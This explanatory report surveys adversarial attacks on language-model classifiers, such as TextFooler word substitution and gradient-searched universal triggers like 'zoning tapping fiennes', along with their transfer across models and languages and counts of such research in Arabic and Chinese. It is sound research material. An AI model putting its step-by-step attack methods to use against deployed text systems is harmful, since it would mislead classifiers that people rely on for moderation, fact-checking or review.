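# Universal text attacks across models and languages, and adversarial research in Arabic and Chinese

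## What a universal text attack is and why it is still a goal

A universal text attack would be one fixed change to text that makes any language model fail, on any input and in any language. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to label or write text. The idea comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make such programs err. Researchers have built attacks that meet part of this definition, such as a few words that make one model fail when placed in front of almost any sentence, but nobody has shown one that works across all models, inputs and languages.

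Research on adversarial attacks started with images. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, trace it to a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues, which showed that image-recognition networks are easy to mislead. They credit Papernot and colleagues with the first adversarial examples for text, in 2016. Large language models have since widened the use of language software and, as Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025) point out in *Adversarial natural language processing overview challenges and policy implications*, made it more exposed to attack.

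### An altered film review

A sentiment classifier, a model that sorts text into positive and negative, correctly labelled this line from a film review as negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, then changed three words, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The classifier labelled the new version positive.

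The new line is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered so that a model errs although a human reader would still give the original answer. The alteration, called the *perturbation*, can be a swapped character, a replaced word or an added phrase. The model under attack is the *victim model*. An attacker with *white-box* access can inspect the victim's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and compute its gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each part of the input. An attacker with *black-box* access can only submit text and see the output. Jin and colleagues had black-box access, but their attack needed the victim's confidence in each label as well as the label, and a deployed service may withhold those confidence scores.

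Before a model processes a sentence, software cuts it into *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. An attacker can change characters, words or whole sentences, but these changes affect the model only by changing the tokens.

The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs on which it has the intended effect. For classifiers, the rate covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, because the attack did not cause the other errors. On a set of short film reviews, an attack by Jin and colleagues lowered the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, from 86.0% to 11.5%. Its success rate was therefore (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or about 87%. Papers on images often report the fooling ratio instead, which counts every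 changed label, whether or not the original label was correct.

An attack *transfers* when it succeeds on a model, task or language it was not built for. The most common defence is *adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacked examples with their correct labels.

### Why text resists small changes

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can follow the gradient and change the brightness of individual pixels by a fraction of a percent, and the result is still a picture. Text cannot be changed in such small steps, because no word lies a tenth of the way from "contrived" to "engineered". An attacker with white-box access can compute which direction to move a token's embedding, but the move will usually end at a point that corresponds to no token.

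Sentences also vary in length, while image classifiers usually take pictures of one size, so a perturbation for images can be a single grid of numbers that the attacker adds to every picture. For text, the attacker has to decide what counts as "the same change". It could be, for example, an identical phrase in front of every sentence or an identical shift to every token's embedding. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes published work of both kinds.

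Huq and Pervin note that people can overlook an altered pixel but usually notice an altered word, and that replacing one word can completely change the meaning of a sentence. Jin and colleagues list such failures from their own system. In one, the system replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other", because the two verbs are close in meaning in one sense of "show". Another occurred in textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A picture caption about a kid running implies that "a kid is running", but not that "a girl is running", so a model that changes its answer when "girl" replaces "kid" is right to do so.

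For this reason text researchers add conditions that image researchers can mostly do without. Jin and colleagues require that people still assign the same label, that the meaning stays the same and that the text reads naturally. In symbols, for a text X, a model F and an altered text X′:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Here Sim is a similarity score and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. Sim is only another program's estimate of whether two sentences mean the same thing, so careful studies also ask human judges. Image researchers don't have this problem, because they can calculate exactly how much each pixel has changed.

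### The two-step word attack

Most of the attacks that Huq and Pervin reviewed find the words that matter most to the prediction, then replace them. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, is a clear example.

It begins by deleting each word in turn and asking the victim to classify what is left. If F_Y(X) is the victim's confidence in the original label Y, the importance of word i is the drop

I(i) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without word i).

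TextFooler ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's confidence. If a classifier is 95% confident that a review is negative, and 70% confident after "contrived" is deleted, the word scores 0.25. If a deletion flips the label, the score also includes the gain in confidence for the new label. A word whose deletion takes the classifier from 95% negative to 60% positive scores 1.10, which is 0.55 for the lost confidence in "negative" plus 0.55 for the gain in "positive". TextFooler skips very common words such as "the", since changing them tends to break the grammar.

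The system replaces words one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms from embeddings that other researchers had tuned for that purpose, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It tries each one in the sentence and discards any that push the sentence-similarity score below the threshold. If any remaining candidates flip the victim model's label, the system uses the one that best preserves the meaning, and the attack ends. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most reduces the model's confidence and moves on to the next word.

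Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 test items from each of five English datasets:

| Dataset | Average words per text | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
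| News topics | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Fake-news detection | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |

Much of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words. Replacing the same share of randomly chosen words lowered BERT's accuracy on the short reviews only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the ranked attack. On news topics, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%.

Human judges found the altered film reviews nearly as grammatical as the originals (4.01 against 4.22 on a five-point scale), and their labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time. On entailment, the labels agreed 85% of the time. Some of the disagreement is ordinary human inconsistency, but some must come from sentences whose meaning changed, and those are not adversarial examples. High success rates for word attacks are therefore slightly overstated.

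The plan is still in use. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) ranks the words of Arabic posts with SHAP, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a prediction among the words, and alters them starting with the most important.

The TextFooler procedure works on many models, but it is far from a universal attack because it must find a new perturbation for every text, which takes hundreds or thousands of queries to the victim model. The altered texts also transfer poorly between models. When Jin and colleagues altered long film reviews to mislead a simpler network, BERT still classified 90.2% of them correctly, almost exactly its accuracy on the unaltered reviews. Transfer was better on entailment, where accuracy on another model's adversarial examples ranged from 49.4% to 67.7%. Adversarial training helped a little.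 After it, a new attack on the short reviews left BERT with 18.7% accuracy, up from 11.5%, and had to change more words.

### Universal over inputs, models or languages

The word "universal" has at least three senses in this literature, and an attack can have one of these properties without the others.

An attack is *input-universal* if the same perturbation works on nearly all inputs to a given model. The standard case in text is the *universal trigger*, a fixed sequence of tokens that causes errors when an attacker adds it to many different inputs. An attack is *model-universal* if it works on nearly all models of a stated class, and *language-universal* if it works in nearly all languages of a stated set. An attack can generalize over models without generalizing over inputs, or the reverse. For example, a single altered sentence can mislead every classifier in a collection, and a trigger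 can make one English classifier fail on every review.

The qualifications "nearly all" and "stated class" are necessary because no perturbation can work on every model. For example, a classifier that labels every text negative never changes its output. A claim of universality means little unless it specifies which models and languages it covers.

The same added text is a different change in different languages. Any reader would notice an English phrase in front of a Chinese sentence, and translating the phrase produces a different string of tokens. An attack could instead apply the same kind of operation in every language, such as swapping neighbouring characters, but then only the method is universal. *Expanding Scope* (2023), for example, adapted an English word-substitution attack to Chinese. It kept the workflow but took the replacements from methods made for Chinese, such as homophone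 substitution, which exchanges a word or character for another that sounds the same. The paper predicts that the workflow will extend to more languages, but describes it as uncertain whether the attacks would still have high success rates and produce fluent text.

Average success rates can hide how far an attack is from universality. Suppose an attack is tested on five models in two languages, using translations of the same inputs, and succeeds on 80% of inputs in each of the ten model-language pairs. If it succeeds on the same inputs in every pair, then 80% of inputs work across all ten. If success in each pair is independent of success in the others, only about 11% do (0.8^10). The share can even be zero, because the attack fails on a fifth of the inputs in each pair, and five pairs with non-overlapping failures are enough to cover every input. Under independence, an attack would need a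 success rate of about 97.8% in each pair to reach 80% across all ten. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only a rate for each model or language, without checking whether the attack succeeds on the same inputs.

### From pictures to triggers

The idea of one perturbation for all inputs comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They looked for a single faint pattern v that would change the label k(x) of most natural images x, subject to two conditions:

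‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

The number ξ caps the strength of the pattern, and δ is the share of images whose labels may stay unchanged. The algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of images. Whenever the pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest addition that would, adds it, and scales the total back to the cap if necessary. It repeats the pass until the share of unchanged labels is at most δ.

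The patterns were learned from 10,000 images and could change brightness by at most 10 levels on a scale of roughly 250. On a separate set of 50,000 images, they changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels, depending on the network. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. A pattern learned from only 500 images changed over 30% of labels on one network.

The researchers then applied each pattern to the five networks for which they had not computed it, and it changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of labels. They called the patterns "doubly universal", across images and networks, but only "to some extent". That qualification matters because a pattern could leave up to six in ten labels unchanged, well short of changing "nearly all" of them. Later usage is narrower, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains that "universal" refers to transfer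 across images, not models.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They used gradients to find short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to any input from a dataset. The method handles the discreteness of text but doesn't hide the triggers from readers, who can easily notice them because most are strings of unrelated words.

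### Why researchers want one

The clearest reason to study universal attacks is that they threaten systems an attacker cannot inspect. TextFooler has to query its victim repeatedly for each text, whereas a universal trigger needs no access to the victim when someone uses it. Wallace and colleagues stress that whoever finds a trigger could pass it on to people with no technical skill. If the trigger also transferred between models, an attacker could find it using a private model trained on similar data, without any access to the real target. Defenders want to know whether such a trigger exists before an attacker finds it.

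The threat is limited because a fixed string is easy to block once it becomes known. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also observes that simple heuristics can detect the ungrammatical sequences of earlier work. Longer triggers do more damage but are easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about images, where a perturbation that makes a system fail on every input soon attracts attention. Some later research therefore looks for triggers that read like natural phrases.

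A universal attack would also help diagnose weaknesses in models. A trigger that works on thousands of sentences has to exploit something general in what the model learned, whereas an adversarial example made for one sentence may exploit a quirk of that sentence. Wallace and colleagues used their triggers to confirm that entailment models rely on biases in their training data. An attack that worked across models and languages would point to a weakness they share, perhaps in their training data or design, and repairing one model at a time would not remove it.

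Finally, a universal text attack would give defences a harder test. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on images carrying ten known universal patterns, a newly computed pattern still changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7%. Zhang and colleagues find the small gain unsurprising, since training on fixed patterns makes a network robust only to those patterns. Computing new patterns throughout training works better, but if each attack takes N steps, training can take N + 1 times as long. Among text defences, Huq and Pervin likewise found none that could handle every type of attack they reviewed, and they note that adversarial training requires the defender to know the attacks beforehand.

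### What the surveys left open

A 2019 survey of adversarial texts in English and Chinese, revised in 2021, found no well-performing adversarial examples that could mislead every network. It proposed that researchers look for perturbations that would work for any model on any text. This is nearly the full goal of a universal text attack, but it leaves open whether "any text" includes text in every language.

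Huq and Pervin made a similar-sounding but much narrower claim in 2020. They wrote that universal perturbation had "still not been introduced for textual data", whereas image researchers could generate a single perturbation that fools "the model". Their claim is about perturbations that work across many inputs to one model. Taken literally, it was already out of date, because Wallace and colleagues had published their triggers in 2019, and Huq and Pervin describe those triggers elsewhere in the same survey. Zhang and colleagues list two more universal attacks on text classifiers from 2019. Huq and Pervin may have meant a perturbation that readers would overlook, as they overlook the patterns in images, but they do not make that distinction. Their claim is therefore poor evidence that input-universal attacks on text were missing in 2020.

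These surveys took up transfer between languages late. *Beyond Boundaries* (2023) sorts transferable attacks on AI systems by whether they cross instances, domains, modalities (such as images and sound), models, tasks or hardware, but does not include languages. *Semantic Stealth* (2024) recommends that future research study how attacks transfer between languages and how to make multilingual models, which train on text in many languages, more resistant. Studying how well attacks transfer is a more modest goal than finding one that works everywhere, and it requires experiments in more than one language. Such experiments were still scarce for Arabic in 2026, when Alajmi and colleagues described the robustness of Arabic models as "very understudied".

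## What literature counts show about Arabic and Chinese

Counting papers and datasets by language gives firmer evidence of how much a language has been studied than a phrase like "very understudied", which reflects what its writer has read. Several groups of researchers have published such counts since 2025, and English dominates every count that includes it. The counts are less informative about Arabic and Chinese, because most cover the safety of chat models, which only partly overlaps with research on adversarial examples, and because the researchers searched mostly in English.

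### Safety papers at language-technology conferences

The largest count, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), covers the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology, from 2020 to 2024. The researchers chose these venues because they expected to find more languages there than at general machine-learning conferences. They found nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, discarded the 28% unrelated to language model safety, and recorded which languages each remaining paper studied. If a paper did not name its language, they checked the datasets it used. When two people labelled the same papers separately, their lists of languages overlapped almost completely (0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical lists).

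| Year | English only | Other languages, with or without English | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues describe the language gap as growing, and in absolute terms it did grow, from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the number of safety papers rose more than twentyfold over the same period, which would widen the absolute gap even if the balance between languages stayed the same. The balance hardly moved after 2022, and the high share for 2020 comes from only seven papers. Yong and colleagues' own figures also don't support their claim that the increase is "disproportionately concentrated in English-only research", since English-only papers multiplied by 4.5 between 2023 and 2024 and the others by 4.4.

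English appears in roughly 190 of the papers, including those that study it alongside other languages. Chinese comes second, with around 20 papers in five years. The review gives no figure for Arabic but places it below Chinese. It describes both, along with Spanish, as languages of "moderate representation" that appear mainly in papers covering many languages. Paper counts therefore overstate how closely researchers have studied Arabic and Chinese, because a study that runs one translated test in twenty languages adds as much to the Arabic total as a study devoted to Arabic.

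The tenfold gap also does not measure research on adversarial examples. Yong and colleagues sort safety papers into six topics: jailbreaking (getting a chat model past its safeguards), toxicity and bias, factual errors, privacy, policy, and alignment. A word-replacement attack on a film-review classifier does not clearly fit any of these, and its abstract may never use the word "safety". The closest topic is jailbreaking, which is one of the two topics where English dominates most, along with alignment.

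### Security papers

A 2025 review by Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, is closer to this report's subject. They searched the ACL's online archive for "security" combined with terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor" (a weakness that an attacker plants in a model, usually through its training data), and selected 80 papers from 2019 to 2024. They mainly studied research ethics but also listed the languages in each paper. English appears in 97% of the papers, Chinese in three papers and Arabic in two.

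Of the 80 papers, 33 deal with adversarial attacks or defences, and 28 of those use English as their only human language. Two include Chinese, one covers Arabic, one covers Tibetan, and one adds French and German to English. Of the two that include Chinese, one presents a software toolkit for attacks and the other compares languages in machine translation, so neither studies Chinese in its own right. The Arabic paper studies only Arabic and appeared at a student research workshop.

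These counts are too small to show which of the two languages has received more research. Lent and colleagues estimate that their sample holds about 35% of the security papers at the main ACL venues, and a different sample of that size might have reversed the order. The sample contains no Chinese attack paper from 2023, although *Expanding Scope* adapted English attacks to Chinese that year. The search term may be part of the reason, since many researchers who study altered text use the word "robustness" rather than "security".

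### Datasets

*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 were in English only, 10 in Chinese only and one in Arabic only, while 16 combined English with other languages. The ten-to-one ratio of Chinese-only to Arabic-only datasets is the clearest difference between the two languages in any of these reviews.

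The reviewers started with 44 datasets they already knew, gained 51 from suggestions after publicising the list on Twitter and Reddit, and found 49 more by following references. They avoided a keyword search because, they explain, combinations of likely words return thousands of results and still miss datasets that never mention safety, such as collections of toxic conversations. China blocks both Twitter and Reddit, so the review probably undercounts Chinese datasets.

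Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, analysed 43 studies that appeared between June 2021 and June 2025. Chinese was the most common language, with 22 datasets, followed by French (19), Italian (18), Spanish and Arabic. The review gives no exact number for Arabic, but 41.0% of the datasets include some Afro-Asiatic language, the family of Arabic, Hebrew and Hausa, so Arabic's share can be no higher than that. The researchers say they left out papers on a single language because their methods and findings resembled the rest, although ten of the datasets they describe cover only one language. Any such exclusion removes the focused studies that Yong and colleagues found to be rare. The review also covers safety in general, and only 30% of its datasets explicitly include adversarial examples.

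Such totals can be misleading, as an August 2026 audit of datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French shows, though it did not cover Arabic or Chinese. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) treated each language's part of a dataset as a separate "slice" and checked how it was produced, who had reviewed it and whether anyone could download it. They found ten slices for Swahili and only eight for French, but several of the Swahili ones relabel the same tweets or re-test the same prompts. One Swahili resource with 101,014 labelled items merges three collections that the audit had already counted. In another dataset, a single process translated the same kind of policy text into Hausa and Swahili. The Swahili version scored 93.30 for translation quality, while the Hausa version scored 66.37, below the minimum the dataset's creators had set.

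Nobody has audited the Arabic and Chinese portions in this way. There is reason to expect similar problems, because Krasnodębska and colleagues found many studies that relied entirely on machine translation of existing tests. The Arabic part of a multilingual dataset may be a few hundred machine-translated sentences that no Arabic speaker has read.

| Review | What it counts | Total | English only | Chinese | Arabic |
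|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | Safety papers at ACL venues, 2020–2024 | 218 | 169 | About 20 | No figure; fewer than Chinese |
| Lent and colleagues | Security papers in the ACL archive, 2019–2024 | 80 | 72 | 3 | 2 |
| Lent and colleagues, adversarial papers only | Attacks and defences | 33 | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| Röttger and colleagues | Open safety datasets, 2018–2024 | 144 | 113 | 10 in Chinese only | 1 in Arabic only |
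| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Datasets in 43 studies beyond English, 2021–2025 | 43 studies | Outside its scope | 22 | No figure; fifth |
| Onuoha and colleagues | Datasets with Hausa, Swahili or French | 20 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

### What the searches miss

Chinese-language journals publish a good deal of attack research, none of which appears in counts of ACL papers. 张 (2025) selected nine "mainstream" Chinese attack methods that rank words by importance, which was possible only because a body of work already existed, for *中文对抗攻击下的 ChatGPT 鲁棒性评估* (an evaluation of ChatGPT's robustness to Chinese adversarial attacks) in the *Journal of Software*. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification*, also describe an established set of Chinese methods, mainly replacing characters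 with their traditional forms or with homophones, before proposing their own. Two more journal papers introduce new methods for Chinese, one by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) and the other, *Chinese Adversarial Examples Generation Based on Adaptive Beam Search Algorithm*, by Xia and Zhang (2025).

These four papers come from four different journals over three years, while Lent and colleagues' six-year sample contained two attack papers with any Chinese. Four examples are not a systematic count, so they show that the ACL figures are too low but not by how much. Chinese researchers have also written surveys. *Survey of Adversarial Attack, Defense and Robustness Analysis for Natural Language Processing* sorts the literature by how each attack or defence works, not by language, so it does not give a total for Chinese. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024)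 cites another review, from the *Journal of Chinese Information Processing*.

There seems to be no published count of attack papers for Arabic. Regional journals and conferences may hold work that the large English-language indexes miss, but how much is unknown. Reviews of languages with little data don't provide a count either. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 studies, and the languages they named in their search were Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic. Arabic and Chinese are too large to be the focus of such a review, but they also get little attention in reviews dominated by English.

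The counts can show that Chinese and Arabic receive far less attention than English, but not that attack or safety researchers neglect them more than other language-technology researchers do. Testing that would require comparing the share of safety papers at ACL venues that study only English, which is 77%, with the share for language-technology papers in general. Yong and colleagues suspect that the inequality is worse in safety research, but they did not measure it.

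### Is a shortage of data to blame?

Alajmi and colleagues attribute the small number of Arabic studies to scarce resources, the complexity of the language and its many dialects. The first reason doesn't fit the standard classification of languages well. That classification, which Joshi and colleagues published in 2020, puts both Arabic and Mandarin Chinese in the top of six classes. Languages in the top class, the "Winners", have plenty of text, much of it labelled for training, and strong support from industry and governments. Those in the bottom class, the "Left-Behinds", have virtually no usable digital text.

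English and Chinese are both in the class of languages with the most data, so scarcity of data in this broad sense cannot explain the tenfold gap between them. The argument is weaker for Arabic because the classes are coarse, and Arabic has more data than most languages but less than the largest European ones. Onuoha and colleagues note that researchers disagree even about how to classify Swahili, which ranks low by its share of web text and in the middle by the number of datasets available.

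*A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that every attack it tried performed poorly in Arabic, unlike in the other four languages. Arabic made up far less of the text used to train the underlying model, and far less of the sentence pairs used to train the attack, than the other languages did. This supports scarce data as an explanation, but the paper also suggests a linguistic one. Arabic words change form heavily, and the language is structured differently from the other four, so a method that works in those may not work in Arabic. The paper recommends models and word-splitting software made for Arabic, some of which had existed for years, so part of the apparent shortage came from using general multilingual tools. Word attacks also need resources such as synonym lists and similarity measures, which a language can lack even when ordinary text is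 plentiful.

### Venues, benchmarks, incentives and dialects

Publication venues probably account for some of the gap in Chinese. A quarter of the safety papers on a single non-English language appeared at workshops, compared with 17% of English-only papers. Yong and colleagues take this as a sign that these non-English papers face a higher barrier at prestigious conferences, and they suggest that reviewers may prefer multilingual studies. Both ideas are plausible, but testing them would require data on rejections, and the review covers only published papers. Chinese researchers can also publish in many domestic journals, and the ACL count misses the research that appears there.

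Benchmarks, the shared test sets researchers use to compare results, tend to stay in the language they started in. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones, most of which were in English. Researchers can compare a new English attack with years of earlier results on the same sentences, while a researcher starting in Arabic may first have to build the test. English is so much the default that 50.6% of the English-only papers in the review by Yong and colleagues never name the language they study, while every paper on other languages does.

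Most author affiliations in the sample of Lent and colleagues are in Asia, yet English appears in 97% of the papers, so researchers' location does not explain their choice of language. The affiliations are counted by continent, so they do not show how many authors work in Chinese- or Arabic-speaking places. Even so, the figures suggest that many researchers who could have studied another language chose English, perhaps because English results are easier to compare and publish. Yong and colleagues point to a related habit, which earlier researchers named "square-one bias": people who look beyond a model's accuracy usually add only one other concern, such as safety or more languages.

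Companies show a similar pattern. Yong and colleagues checked the published technical reports of 24 leading chat models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and testing in more than one language.

Dialects matter more for Arabic because its speakers write both a shared standard language and regional varieties, and an attack that replaces words needs suitable synonyms and competent judges for each variety. The counts don't show this extra work. Krasnodębska and colleagues merged the variants of each language because many papers don't say which one they used, so a dataset counted as Arabic may represent only one variety. Still, dialects cannot explain why there are so few studies of standard Arabic, which researchers in every Arab country can read.

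No one has yet measured how much each of these causes contributes. *Expanding Scope* concluded that the English system for generating adversarial examples works in Chinese, given suitable methods for splitting text into words, altering it and checking the result. The small number of Chinese attack papers at ACL venues is therefore more likely to come from researchers' choices of benchmark and venue than from the technical difficulty of working in Chinese.

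### Different gaps for Chinese and Arabic

Chinese can be called "neglected" only in the English-language venues that these reviews cover. It is the second most studied language in one review and the most common language other than English in another, and the literature on attacks in China's domestic journals is large enough to have its own standard methods and surveys. Much of the gap comes from where the work is published, so anyone who reads only ACL papers will underestimate how much Chinese researchers have tested. China's minority languages are a separate case. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* describes its work on Tibetan as a preliminary exploration and calls on other researchers to take up the subject.

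The available counts suggest that Arabic is understudied. It appears fairly often in multilingual datasets, but only one of 33 adversarial papers in one sample, and one of 144 safety datasets in another, covers Arabic alone. Nobody knows how much research has been published in regional venues. A search of those venues could narrow the gap, but it would have to find a substantial literature to bring Arabic level with Chinese.

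## Experiments with one trigger across many inputs and models

A universal trigger is the easiest universal text attack to test, because researchers only have to add the same few tokens to many inputs and count the errors. Since 2019, they have found triggers that make a single English model fail on most inputs of one kind. These triggers work far less reliably on other models, and a trigger that makes one model fail can have no effect on a closely related one.

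### How the search works

Wallace and colleagues turned the search for a trigger into an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a wrong label, such as "negative" for a set of positive reviews, and looks for the token sequence t that gives the lowest average loss:

t* = argmin_t E_{x∼D} [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

Here x is an input from the dataset D, (t; x) is that input with the trigger in front, f is the model and ỹ is the wrong label. E is the average over the inputs. The loss L measures how far the model is from predicting ỹ. For a classifier, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives ỹ, so it is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.01 when it is 99%. A universal trigger has to lower the average loss, whereas an attack on one text would minimise the loss for that text alone.

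Trying every sequence is impractical. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word triggers, and the attacker would have to run each one on many inputs. Wallace and colleagues instead used the gradient to estimate which replacements would help. For the token at position i, the estimated best replacement is

e_i* = argmin_{e′ ∈ V} (e′ − e_i) · ∇L

where e_i is the embedding of the current token, V is the set of all token embeddings, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at e_i, averaged over a batch of inputs. The product estimates how much the loss would change if e′ took the place of e_i. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current token sat at (1, 0) and the gradient were (0.5, −0.2). Switching to a token at (0, 1) would change the loss by about (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.2) = −0.7, while switching to a token at (2, 1) would raise it by about 0.3. The token at (0, 1) is the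 better choice.

This first-order estimate treats the loss as a straight line, so it is accurate close to the current token but less reliable for most other tokens, which are far away. The search can therefore use it to shortlist tokens for each position, then run the model to measure their real loss. It starts from a filler such as "the" repeated three times and replaces tokens until the trigger stops changing. It compares only real tokens, so it never ends at a point that matches no word. The attacker needs white-box access to one model during the search.

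According to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Gao and Oates instead shifted every token's embedding by the same small amount. An attacker who can only submit text cannot apply such a shift, so the later experiments mostly use words.

### A toy example with two models

Suppose a classifier, model A, gives six positive reviews the scores below and labels a review negative if its score is under zero. A trigger lowers each score by 6. Model B gives the reviews the same scores, but the trigger lowers them by only 1.

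| Score without trigger | Model A with trigger | Model B with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −4 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 2 |
| 3.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 3 |

The trigger flips model A's predictions on all six reviews and model B's on one. The two models behave identically on the unaltered reviews, so accuracy on ordinary text does not predict how a model will respond to a trigger.

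The example also shows that a trigger can lower the loss without causing many errors. If the scores are log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a review is positive), the average loss for the label "negative" starts at 2.57. With the trigger, it drops to 0.05 in model A and 1.75 in model B. Model B's loss has fallen by about a third, yet five of its six answers are still correct. Real triggers shift the scores of some inputs much more than others.

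### Film reviews and sentence pairs

The 2019 sentiment tests by Wallace and colleagues mainly targeted an LSTM, a type of network that processes text one word at a time and was common before BERT. They barred sentiment words from the triggers because putting "awful" in front of a good review might change a human reader's answer too. For positive reviews, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those words to the front of the reviews lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%, an attack success rate of about 66%. A one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46%, while a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

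Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, repeated the attack on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT:

| Study | Model | Reviews | Trigger length | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | LSTM | Positive | 3 words | 86.2 | 29.1 |
| Wallace and colleagues | LSTM | Negative | 3 words | 86.6 | 23.6 |
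| Subhash and colleagues | DistilBERT | Positive | 5 tokens | 89.2 | 2.4 |
| Subhash and colleagues | DistilBERT | Positive | 10 tokens | 89.2 | 0.4 |
| Subhash and colleagues | DistilBERT | Negative | 5 tokens | 92.4 | 10.0 |
| Subhash and colleagues | DistilBERT | Negative | 10 tokens | 92.4 | 1.6 |

DistilBERT's more modern design gave no protection against a trigger built on the model itself. Its final accuracies were lower than the LSTM's, but its triggers were longer, so the results don't prove that it is the weaker model. At ten tokens, the success rates are 99.6% and 98.3%, which meets the definition of an input-universal attack for DistilBERT on this kind of text.

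Entailment models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, were even easier to mislead. Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of the second sentence. When the correct answer was "entailment", the word "nobody" lowered one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03%. Because "nobody" is a negation, a reader might also see a contradiction. But "championship", which no reader would think reverses the meaning of a sentence, lowered the same model's accuracy to 0.83%.

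The triggers work largely because of the training data, in which certain words appear far more often in the second sentence when the correct answer is "contradiction". "Nobody" has the strongest such association. Words picked by this statistic alone, without any trigger search, worked nearly as well, and "tv" by itself brought one model down to 1.45% accuracy. The attack was weakest on pairs whose correct answer was "contradiction", where the five best words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot create that overlap for every pair.

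The objection that a trigger can change the correct label is stronger in fact-checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), 8 of the 18 best triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "neither", which can make a true claim false. Triggers were less effective when the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning. Without that requirement, some of the attack's successes are claims whose correct label has changed.

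### What fluency costs

Strings like "zoning tapping fiennes" are easy to spot. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out that the words in this one occur an average of 14 times each in the training data, compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary reviews. A filter could block such triggers by checking for rare words.

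To get more natural triggers, they used a program that turns a list of random numbers into an English phrase, and adjusted the numbers with gradients instead of adjusting the words. The search had to stay close to its random starting point because the program produces poor English when its input is unusual. They ran the search from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting phrases by a combination of damage and fluency. One of these phrases, "combined energy efficiency", left the classifier with 20.0% accuracy when placed in front of negative reviews.

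The table compares their eight-word triggers with triggers of the same length from the 2019 method:

| Inputs | No trigger (%) | Natural trigger (%) | 2019 method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0 | 27.0 | 15.5 |
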